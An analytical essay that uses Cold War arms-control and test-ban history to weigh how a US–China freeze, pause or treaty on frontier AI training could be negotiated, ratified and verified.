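In 1972 Senator Henry Jackson complained that the Interim Agreement fixed the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in payload, the weight each side's missiles could carry, and left the Soviet Union free to multiply its warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, answered in a secret cable, *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that critics should compare the agreement with what would happen without one. The United States had no programme that would have increased its payload in the next five years, so the freeze stopped nothing it had planned. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, according to the briefing notes, and could have had 80 to 85 by 1977 instead of the 62 the agreement allowed.

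Kissinger was right about the comparison, but his defence shows why the freeze achieved so little. The United States had agreed not to build things it wasn't building. American officials expected their next submarine, the Trident, to be ready just as the five years ended, and thought this would strengthen their position in the next round of talks. The Soviet lead worried the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he supported the agreement only because Nixon promised to modernise American forces. In the Congressional Record for 1972, one senator made the opposite complaint to Jackson's, pointing out that the main reason for multiple warheads had been to get through missile defences, which the two governments had just agreed to limit.

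The Soviet advantage in launchers did not become permanent. Congress adopted Jackson's amendment urging the president not to accept inferior levels in any future treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), and the two sides agreed on equal ceilings in Vladivostok two years later. The fear that a temporary arrangement would outlast its term was better founded. President Bush made a related complaint about the 1994 agreement with North Korea, which he called a mere freeze when he wanted complete dismantlement. In 2013 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the Iranian freeze a historic mistake because Iran kept its centrifuges while sanctions began to loosen.

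Wit and his co-authors reply that a good agreement leaves a country better off every day the other side complies, and not much worse off if it cheats. They accept that some agreements fail this test, such as one that lets a rival prepare openly for a sudden breakout. Their test seems better than asking whether a freeze solves the whole problem, but it is also the hardest for an AI freeze to meet.

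### A first freeze for AI

Recent proposals for AI treaties contain little about this stage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier of the two MIRI drafts, accepts in a note that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of stopping AI research later. It advises against such steps because it considers the situation already out of hand, though it mentions that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer them. The staged path of Scher and colleagues has no temporary freeze either. However, the MIRI drafts contain definitions and procedures that negotiators could use in an interim freeze.

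The simplest thing to freeze would be the size of training runs. The American and Chinese governments could agree that no developer would start a run larger than the largest anyone had completed by the day of signature. Such a freeze would repeat the main fault of SALT I, which limited the number of missiles but not their quality. At the yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the effective cap would rise by a factor of about 1.7 over six months, which both governments could probably tolerate. A five-year cap like SALT's would be almost meaningless by the end unless it also covered research into better training methods.

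A shared cap would favour the country that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, so a six-month freeze at the American level could erase much of the American lead. Holding each country to its own largest run would favour the United States, because China would be agreeing to stay second. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could accept unequal numbers partly because the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States led in warheads. A similar trade might be possible if the freeze let both countries keep building data centres, because the United States has the advantage in chips. American officials could then tell Congress that they had given up only a few months of their lead.

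North Korea's uranium programme shows the danger of freezing one route to a capability while leaving another open. An AI freeze could adopt two rules from MIRI's draft, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training and forbids governments to split up groups of chips to get under the limits. It would be harder to cover the use of existing models for AI research, which could help a developer advance without any large training run and would be nearly impossible to detect from outside. If negotiators couldn't verify a limit on it, they would do better to name it as an open question and set a date for talks. A discovery like the one the Americans made in 2002 would then be less likely to destroy the whole agreement. Definitions also need to be settled in advance. In 1972 the superpowers could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile, so the United States could only announce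 its own definition and hope that the Soviet Union would respect it.

The IAEA already had inspection agreements with Iran and North Korea before their freezes, whereas no agency inspects AI. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find, count and move all their larger clusters of chips into declared buildings, which is two-thirds of a six-month freeze. A first freeze would have to cover far fewer sites, perhaps only the biggest data centres, which satellites can see. Governments would have to agree on the list of sites before signing so that inspectors could start at once. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the superpowers let inspectors check their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Starting small would also avoid a delay like the two months before Iran's freeze took effect.

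China would presumably want some relief from American export controls on advanced chips. Selling China chips would repeat the problem with North Korea's fuel oil, because the United States could not get them back if the freeze collapsed. Renting China computing power in monitored data centres, under licences that expire with the freeze, would be safer. The United States should also offer only what the president can deliver without a yearly vote on funds, since irregular oil deliveries gave North Korea a grievance.

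The freeze should begin on the day of signature, as SALT I did, so that companies have no time to rush through a larger run. It should end after six months unless both governments renew it, which would force them to review whether the talks were advancing. Companies might spend those months preparing and start enormous runs the day it lapsed, much as the United States planned to have its new submarines ready in 1977, when SALT I's freeze expired. The Iran negotiators dealt with a similar problem by making sure Iran's usable stockpile did not grow. That would be hard to do with chips if data centre construction continued. The governments could at least require that new chips go into declared sites and that each side give two months' notice before resuming larger runs.

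Finally, the two governments would need a list of what the full treaty must contain and a deadline that the same leaders could meet while still in office. If moving from an AI freeze to a fuller agreement took as long as it did with Iran, they would have to sign the freeze by May 2027 for the current American president to conclude the fuller agreement before his term ends in January 2029.

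## Does a pause speed negotiation or remove the pressure?

A freeze like SALT I requires some negotiation before it begins. A pause can start sooner, because a company or a government can stop on its own. Some people who want an AI treaty therefore want a pause first, to gain time for the talks. But if a pause makes governments feel safe, they may stop bargaining. Nuclear testing offers the best evidence, because the nuclear powers halted their tests during two negotiations over a full ban. The first negotiation failed and the second produced a treaty.

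### What a pause does to the cost of waiting

A pause can help negotiators by freezing the technology they are trying to limit. If developers stopped both larger training runs and research into better methods, delegates would not have to keep revising a cap on training runs. Pausing also shows good faith more convincingly than a speech, because it means giving up progress. And it removes a motive for stalling, because a government can't extend its lead by dragging out the talks if neither side is advancing.

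The opposing argument is that a pause removes much of the urgency behind a treaty. If the danger stops growing, leaders lose less with each extra month of talks. One side may also prefer the pause to any treaty on offer, because the pause leaves it ahead or spares it inspections, and then it has no reason to finish negotiating. Politicians can point to the pause when voters ask what they have done, so a temporary measure can end up replacing the treaty.

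In Fearon's model, the expected delay is D/(2c), where D is what the better terms are worth and c is what each side loses in a year without a deal. Both arguments are about c. During a pause, c is the remaining danger plus the cost of the pause, such as lost sales and idle data centres. A pause shortens the talks only if its yearly cost is greater than the yearly danger it removes.

A longer negotiation isn't necessarily a more dangerous one, though. Suppose the better terms are worth 4, and a pause cuts the yearly danger to a quarter:

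| | Danger per year | Other costs of waiting, per year | Expected delay | Danger over the whole talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 0 | 2 years | 2 |
| Painless pause | 0.25 | 0 | 8 years | 2 |
| Pause with some cost | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 years | 0.5 |
| Painful pause | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 year | 0.25 |

The painless pause makes the talks four times as long, so each side faces the same total danger as without a pause. The total falls only if delay still harms them for some other reason. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that leaders judge the danger correctly and that the pause lasts as long as the talks, though a pause probably wouldn't last eight years without a treaty.

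### Nearly three years without tests, 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its most extensive series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. It gave up little by stopping then, but the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. From 1955 to 1957, President Eisenhower had insisted on negotiating a test ban only as part of a larger disarmament package, according to Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* In August 1958 he invited the Soviet government to talks on testing and offered to suspend American tests for a year. The talks opened on 31 October, seven months after the Soviet announcement.

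All sides tested heavily before the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, since the Americans and British had not stopped. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before its own halt began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reports that the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but waited to see what the Soviet Union would do. None of the three governments then tested for two years and ten months, without a written agreement or inspectors.

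The talks went fairly well at first. The magazine cites a calculation that negotiators could settle the details of inspection by October 1959 and install the system in another year. In March 1959 Britain and the United States dropped their demand that a test ban form part of a complete disarmament pact, and in July the Soviet Union accepted ten Western technical proposals for detecting tests at high altitude, according to a chronology in Time. By the spring of 1960 the three governments had agreed on most of a treaty. So in its first eighteen months, the moratorium doesn't seem to have made any of them lose interest.

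But the moratorium did give the Soviet government much of what it wanted without any concession in return. When the talks opened, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked for an agreement to stop testing at once and forever, with talks about inspection later, as Time reported. The moratorium came close to that. While the two sides argued over inspectors, the Soviet Union had a test halt without them. The United States had more to lose from waiting, because its weapons laboratories wanted to test. Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before testing again. After that, the halt depended on each side's reluctance to be the first to break it.

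The moratorium stopped explosions but not preparations for them. Within weeks of its start, the American task force that ran tests in the Pacific was studying how to test bombs on the open sea. Soviet preparations went much further. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and that October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. In a discussion recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA said that Soviet scientists had obviously worked hard on weapon designs since 1958, and that preparations for the new series had probably begun in the spring of 1961. The Americans at that meeting worried most that a treaty would not prevent such preparations either, and that the Soviet Union might resume testing after several years under one.

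*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, classes the test moratorium as a partial success that then failed. It failed for unrelated reasons, above all the U-2 affair and the Berlin crisis. The moratorium probably helped to open the talks and kept them going for a while. But it also let Khrushchev walk away from an almost finished treaty in 1960 without losing the moratorium, which he could end whenever it suited him.

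### Out of sight after 1963

The partial test ban of 1963 was a treaty, but it reduced the pressure for a full ban in the way that a pause might. In its preamble, the three governments promised to keep negotiating until they had ended all tests, but they took another 33 years to agree on a full ban. In that time the superpowers tested more often than before, nearly always underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground.

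The public's main complaint had been fallout, which had largely gone. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964. The treaty can't explain the whole decline, because it probably began before 1963 and relations with the Soviet Union improved after the Cuban missile crisis. But with the public less worried, leaders had little to lose by putting off a full ban, while their weapons laboratories still had a lot to lose by accepting one, so in the model c had fallen but D had not.

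Governments kept up some pressure for a test ban. According to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), most of the conferences that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the twenty years after 1970 failed or achieved nothing because of doubts that the superpowers meant to finish a ban. This embarrassed the superpowers but did not force them to finish one. They agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and they held talks with Britain on a full ban from 1977 to 1980, but the Reagan administration decided not to resume the talks.

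In August 1985 Gorbachev declared a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing, as the Soviet Union had done in 1958. He extended it several times, but the United States kept testing, arguing that it needed to as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its defence. The Soviet Union resumed testing after eighteen months. One useful result of the halt was that Soviet officials let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which no Soviet government had allowed before.

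The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 brought the United States into test-ban talks within seven months, but the longer Soviet halt that began in 1985 led to no negotiations on a full ban. The most likely reason is that in 1958 any country that kept testing was visibly polluting the air with fallout, whereas by 1985 American tests were underground in Nevada and bothered few people outside the state.

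### A moratorium with a deadline, 1992–96

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990 and then declared a moratorium, which Russia continued. France announced its own halt in 1992. That autumn the US Congress amended a spending bill to require the government to pursue a comprehensive test ban and to halt testing immediately for nine months. After that, the law allowed a few tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, but none after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and never conducted any of the tests the law allowed.

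The American change of policy strongly affected the timing. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, said in an oral history published by ADST that most members had been interested in taking up nuclear testing, but for a long time his government was not. Negotiations opened in January 1994, and governments began to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) two years and eight months later, on 24 September 1996, six days before the American deadline.

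The moratoria did not remove the pressure this time, partly because of the American law. Without a treaty, the United States would have had to stop testing for good after September 1996 while its rivals stayed free to test, so delay became worse for Washington as the date approached. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also added pressure because its 25-year term ran out in 1995. The nuclear powers wanted to make that treaty permanent, and in return the other members obtained a promise to finish the test ban by 1996.

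The halt was also incomplete. France resumed testing in the Pacific in September 1995, set off six bombs amid worldwide protests, and stopped for good in January 1996. China tested throughout the negotiations and held its last test on 29 July 1996, when the text was almost final. The other powers' restraint gave China no reason to hurry and may have helped it, since it could improve its weapons while they were not testing theirs. In August, India caused the last delay by refusing to accept a treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The conference in Geneva decided by consensus, so Australia and other supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

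The halt in testing and the treaty probably had the same cause, which limits how much credit the moratoria deserve. The Cold War was over, and neither Washington nor Moscow was in a hurry to design new warheads. Governments that had decided they could live without tests found it easier both to stop testing and to ban it. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiation, treats the treaty as a task still to be finished, because it has never entered into force.

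The whaling moratorium had a review date too, but nobody had to act on it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season and promised to consider other limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits, which the Commission accepted in 1994, but members never agreed on the inspection rules. Any limit above zero needed a three-quarters majority, so governments that opposed all whaling could keep the temporary halt by voting no. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019. The halt was good for whales, but it replaced the agreement on managed whaling it was supposed to lead to.

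### The AI pause debate

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Like the whaling decision, the statement sets conditions for ending the halt but no date. MIRI's drafts avoid the problem that a pause could remove the pressure to negotiate. They make the halt the main content of the treaty, so only its extension to other countries is left to negotiate afterwards. The drawback is that the halt can't begin until the treaty is ready.

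In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures. It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. Developing these tools can't weaken the case for a treaty, because it doesn't reduce the danger. It could also avoid a fault of the 1958 moratorium, which began before anyone could verify compliance.

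In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown worth "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make their models safer. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He wanted the time mainly for safety research, and his plan leaves little for diplomacy. The CTBT took longer than a year or two to negotiate, even after nearly four decades of earlier talks. Governments that hoped to negotiate a full AI treaty during such a slowdown would have to start at the beginning of it or settle for an interim freeze.

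In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection seems to concern a pause by the United States or Anthropic without China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz is right that these are different cases, and much of the argument about pausing ignores the difference.

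Most of the opposition to slowing down has little to do with treaties. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because he wants to keep the American lead, while Chinese state media called it a ploy to delay China, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. That article cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power, so Chinese officials have some reason to suspect a proposal that would preserve that gap. Amodei also wants tighter controls on what China can buy. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". A pause can show good faith only if the rival believes that the country proposing it is giving something up.

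Some analysts' expectations imply that a pause would weaken the case for a treaty, even if they don't say so. In the same article, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that agreement on concrete steps between the two governments "might also need some accident or crisis". Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the American government. They told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect the two presidents to make a deal directly after an AI disaster. They think a treaty is out of reach because the Senate would have to approve it. If they are right that only a disaster will bring a deal, then a pause that prevents the disaster also prevents the deal. That is a poor reason to oppose a pause, since the disaster they describe kills two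 million people, but a better reason to doubt that a pause would lead to a treaty without some other source of pressure.

### Who pauses

A pause by one company would have almost no effect on how fast governments negotiate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company thinks it can slow down alone. Even when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, as Fortune reports, the rest of the industry carried on. Neither Washington nor Beijing loses much by waiting when one company stops, so c hardly changes. But if Anthropic's outside evaluators can confirm that it has slowed down, diplomats will know more about what an inspector could check.

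When one country pauses alone, the two sides no longer lose the same amount by waiting. If one loses c₁ a year and the other c₂, the expected delay becomes D/(c₁ + c₂). If the rival gains exactly what the pausing country loses, the sum stays the same, and so does the expected delay. If the rival gains so much that it loses nothing by waiting, it will never concede, and the country that paused must accept the rival's terms or resume, as Gorbachev did with nuclear testing. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 worked better, but his generals had little interest in keeping them.

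The American lead over China in AI, which Wildeford and Delaney put at about six months in 2025, limits how long the United States could pause development by itself. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one side doesn't work and looks for ways the two countries could check on each other. It cites a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Those voters put pressure on Washington. If an American slowdown satisfied them, much as the end of fallout satisfied the public after 1963, the government would have less reason to keep seeking a deal with China.

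Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. In the model, such a threat raises China's c. It could also make China more stubborn, as Zartman fears pressure can, particularly if Chinese leaders already believe the pause is meant to hold China back.

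A pause by both countries would remove the gain from stalling, and it would probably hurt both of them much more than the test moratorium did. Unlike bombs, AI earns revenue, and AI companies have investors and very large data centres to pay for. According to the model, that should make the talks short. But the model leaves out the possibility that one side ends the pause, and the losses that make a treaty attractive also make ending the pause attractive. Companies with idle chips would probably press their governments for whichever of the two looked quicker.

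Negotiators could improve the odds of a treaty by making the pause stricter than the treaty meant to replace it. If the pause banned training larger models and the treaty allowed it under inspection, companies would gain from the treaty and have a reason to lobby for it. Whalers had the same reason to want an agreement after the 1982 whaling moratorium, but the governments that could outvote them lost nothing by waiting. An AI pause would burden both the American and Chinese governments, and the treaty would need both to agree. MIRI's drafts give companies no such incentive, because their permanent cap is below what developers were already training when MIRI published them. A pause at the present level would restrict AI companies less than MIRI's treaty, so they would have good reason to prefer that the talks continue indefinitely.

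## From signature to working inspections

The time from signature to first inspection has varied even more than the time spent negotiating. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites less than seven months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The first inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention came four years and five months after governments began signing it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature thirty years ago, and no inspector has yet visited a suspected test site under it. Domestic politics and the rules that negotiators wrote into the treaties each explain part of the difference.

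### How a treaty becomes binding

Drafters decide which states must ratify before a treaty takes effect, and sometimes add a waiting period:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 2 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | 6 months |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | 18 states, including three of the United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada | 9 months |
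| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption; not before January 1989 | 15 months |
| NPT, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months |
| BWC, 1972 | The same three and 19 others | 35 months |
| CWC, 1993 | Any 65 states, then 180 days | 51 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states, then 180 days | Not in force after 30 years |

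Which states have to ratify seems to matter more than how many. The BWC needed about half as many ratifications as the NPT but took fifteen months longer to come into force. The US Senate delayed the BWC during a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the NPT was signed, which delayed the Senate's approval of that treaty until March 1969. Both treaties took effect on the day the superpowers completed their ratifications.

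The CWC could take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, before either the United States or Russia, which held by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, had ratified. The countdown put pressure on Washington because, as the Acronym Institute notes, only states that ratified before the treaty took effect could take part in decisions at the first conference in May 1997. The Senate gave its consent on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. Russia joined that December. According to Kelle (1997), in *Implementation of the CWC After the Second Session*, Russia's delay was the main reason the members met again so soon after their first conference.

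The drafters risked the treaty coming into force without either of the countries it was mainly meant to disarm. It worked partly because both governments had already decided to destroy their stocks.

### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have all ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India had not asked to be on the list and, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, called the condition unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

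Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty have not done so: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The treaty had 179 parties by the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it can't take effect for any of them until all nine ratify.

Some of the nine are waiting for each other. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China would probably ratify if the United States did, according to a view cited in an older article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. Egypt has no nuclear weapons and says it supports the ban. But according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive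 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Egypt argues that states can't call for the ban to take effect without also bringing every country into the NPT and getting the nuclear powers to disarm. Egypt's neighbour Israel is outside the NPT, so a dispute over that treaty can hold up the test ban.

A country's refusal to ratify could stop a treaty even before nuclear weapons existed. In 1922 five powers agreed on a treaty covering submarines and poison gas. France refused to ratify it for reasons unrelated to gas, and the treaty never took effect, according to a 1997 fact sheet by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

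The risk that at least one named state will not ratify in time grows quickly with the number of states named. If each has a 95% chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 90% with two states, 60% with ten and about 10% with forty-four. This calculation is rough because governments' decisions are not independent. Ratification by one state can lead a rival to ratify, but a government that knows everyone is waiting for it can also demand more in return for ratifying.

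The test ban has still had some effect. States have carried out fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, though the end of the Cold War and the moratoria explain part of that. In late 2025 the American and Russian governments both threatened to resume testing.

A worldwide AI treaty would have to name the United States and China among the states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The NPT's formula, which required a few named states and a modest number of others, looks better than a long list of names. Drafters might want to name every country with large data centres or chip factories so that developers had nowhere else to go, but that would repeat the mistake of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Trade restrictions on chips could instead bring in the remaining countries after the treaty takes effect.

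If an AI treaty used the Montreal Protocol's condition for taking effect, with computing power measured instead of consumption, the United States could block the treaty alone, but China could not. The US Senate would be unlikely to accept a treaty that could take effect without China. The condition would share this fault with the Protocol's voting rules.

### From entry into force to the first inspection

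A treaty in force may still have no inspectors, and the precedents differ greatly on this:

| | Entry into force to first inspection | What inspectors had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1 month | Almost nothing: the treaty contained the procedures |
| CWC | 1 month | Little: a commission had prepared for four years |
| NPT | About 2 years | A model agreement, then a separate one with each state |
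| IAEA Statute | About 5 years | Rules, and something to inspect |

The IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957, but its Board did not approve any safeguards rules until 1961. India and the Soviet Union were hostile to inspection. The 1961 rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, too small for a commercial power station. The Board extended them to larger reactors in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

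The NPT required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. After the treaty came into force in March 1970, a committee open to all IAEA members wrote a model agreement in under a year, and the Board approved it in 1971. The agency's ten years of practice with its earlier, narrower rules must have helped the committee work quickly. Finland's agreement was the first to come into force, in February 1972.

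Most of the delay came afterwards, because each state negotiated separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NPT gave its original members about two years to finish these negotiations, yet in one dataset richer countries took an average of 9.4 years from joining the treaty to bringing a safeguards agreement into force. A few slow states may account for much of that average. North Korea, for instance, joined in 1985 and had no agreement in force until 1992. In the meantime, it produced the plutonium that later caused the 1994 crisis.

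The 9.4-year figure leaves out some of the wait. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975, after Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to share inspections. That arrangement took effect only in 1977. For the industrial states that worried the superpowers most, full inspections therefore began more than eight years after the NPT opened for signature. Baker finds that the inspection system also missed several secret programmes, including Iraq's, although each came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

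An AI treaty that promised inspections but left each government to work out the terms with a new agency would probably face the same delay. Drafters could avoid this by attaching a single inspection agreement for all members to the treaty, as the CWC's negotiators did, but the talks would then take longer. This approach would save less time in a treaty between only the United States and China, because there would be only two sets of terms to negotiate.

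### The chemical inspectorate

On the day the CWC opened for signature in January 1993, the signatories set up a commission to prepare the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry out the treaty's inspections. The commission first met in The Hague four weeks later. It worked in two phases, according to OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). In the first, a staff of 123 drew up procedures while countries ratified the treaty. The second began with the 65th ratification, when a larger budget took effect and the commission could hire another 106 people.

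The staff setting up the OPCW began training 148 inspectors in January 1997, and by April they had bought about 15,000 items of equipment and opened a laboratory. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997) reports that the first inspection team set out on 1 June 1997, 33 days after the treaty took effect, to a site where the United States was already destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors completed 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of the year. They were on course for about 250 in 1998, according to Kelle's *CWC Update* (1998).

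The slow ratifications may have helped by giving the commission more time. The convention could not take effect before January 1995, and the commission had set 16 July 1994, 180 days before that date, as the earliest start for its second phase. That phase actually began 27 months later. Even so, the commission, which decided everything by consensus, left a list of unsettled questions for the first conference. In April 1997, 97 of its 162 member states still owed money for the second phase, and more than a third of its 1996 budget had not been paid.

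The governments were less ready than the inspectors. Each member had to declare its chemical weapons and relevant factories within 30 days, but only 36% did so, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Eight months after entry into force, 32 of the 105 members had sent no declaration. Planners had expected three countries to declare chemical weapons, but eight declared either weapons or past production, even before Russia joined. The inspectors spent 77% of their working days in the United States, because Russia was not a member for most of the year and no other member was destroying weapons. An AI inspectorate that spent its first year mainly in American data centres while China was still ratifying would have little support in Congress.

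Inspections of American companies took much longer to begin. Congress did not pass the law giving inspectors access to private chemical plants until October 1998, and inspections there began only in 2000, seven years after the United States signed the convention. This is the most worrying precedent for AI, because private companies run nearly all the large American data centres. Congress could avoid a similar delay by voting on such a law together with the treaty.

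### Avoiding the Senate

The US Constitution lets a president ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, or 67 if all vote. A party with 34 seats can therefore block any treaty. But presidents make most international agreements in other ways. Some need only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, which approved the SALT I freeze this way in 1972, about four months after Nixon signed it. Others are executive agreements that the president makes on his own authority, such as the hotline memorandum, which took effect the day it was signed.

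Even a political commitment can take time to take effect. The 2015 deal with Iran began only in January 2016, six months after the governments reached it, because the IAEA first had to confirm that Iran had removed centrifuges and taken other agreed steps. President Trump could later leave it without asking Congress.

Formal ratification gives less protection against a later president withdrawing than it seems to. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty on missile defences, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously thirty years earlier, after giving six months' notice and without a vote. The Senate's consent does create a large group of politicians from both parties who have publicly supported the agreement, which makes leaving it politically harder. A two-year interim freeze on AI could probably do without that support. A permanent cap would have to survive several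 presidents, and China would be taking a risk if it accepted one backed only by the current president's signature.

An AI agreement would also require the government to restrain companies, but an executive agreement or a political commitment binds only the government. A president might be able to use existing powers, such as export controls, for parts of an agreement. But letting foreign inspectors into a private data centre or forbidding a training run would very likely require a new law or the company's consent. A law would need majorities in both houses, and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, instead of the 67 senators needed for a treaty. Avoiding the treaty procedure would therefore save less time for a cap on training than it did for a telephone line or for sanctions on Iran.

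### Starting before ratification

Provisional application can last for decades if governments find it useful, as it did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. It can also end suddenly. Iran provisionally applied the IAEA's stronger inspection rules from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021 under a law its parliament had passed, and inspectors lost their wider access.

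In an AI treaty, both governments could start provisionally with whatever they control directly. They could exchange lists of the largest data centres, give notice of large training runs and let inspectors practise at government-owned computing sites. But each would be giving its rival sensitive information before the rival was fully bound. They could limit this risk by exchanging the information in stages, with each side releasing its next part only after receiving the other's previous one.

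A preparatory commission costs less and commits governments to less. The American and Chinese governments could open one the day they sign a treaty, or even during the talks, because they can train inspectors before agreeing on the final limits. The CWC's commission spent about 115 million guilders, very roughly $65 million, on its first phase between 1993 and 1997, a small fraction of the cost of a single large AI data centre.

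The commission risks becoming permanent. The test ban's signatories set up theirs in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, and the treaty is still not in force. The commission's network of about 300 sensor stations can detect a suspicious explosion, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until all 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires have ratified it. The signatories of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving their commission the right to visit a few declared sites from the start, for a fixed period that they would have to renew together.

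## What must be ready before an AI agreement can be verified

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could adopt a monitoring system that scientists had been developing for almost twenty years. Part of its sensor network was already running in 1995, a year before governments signed the treaty. When governments first tried to design such a system, in 1958, scientists had recorded only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion.

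### Telling bombs from earthquakes

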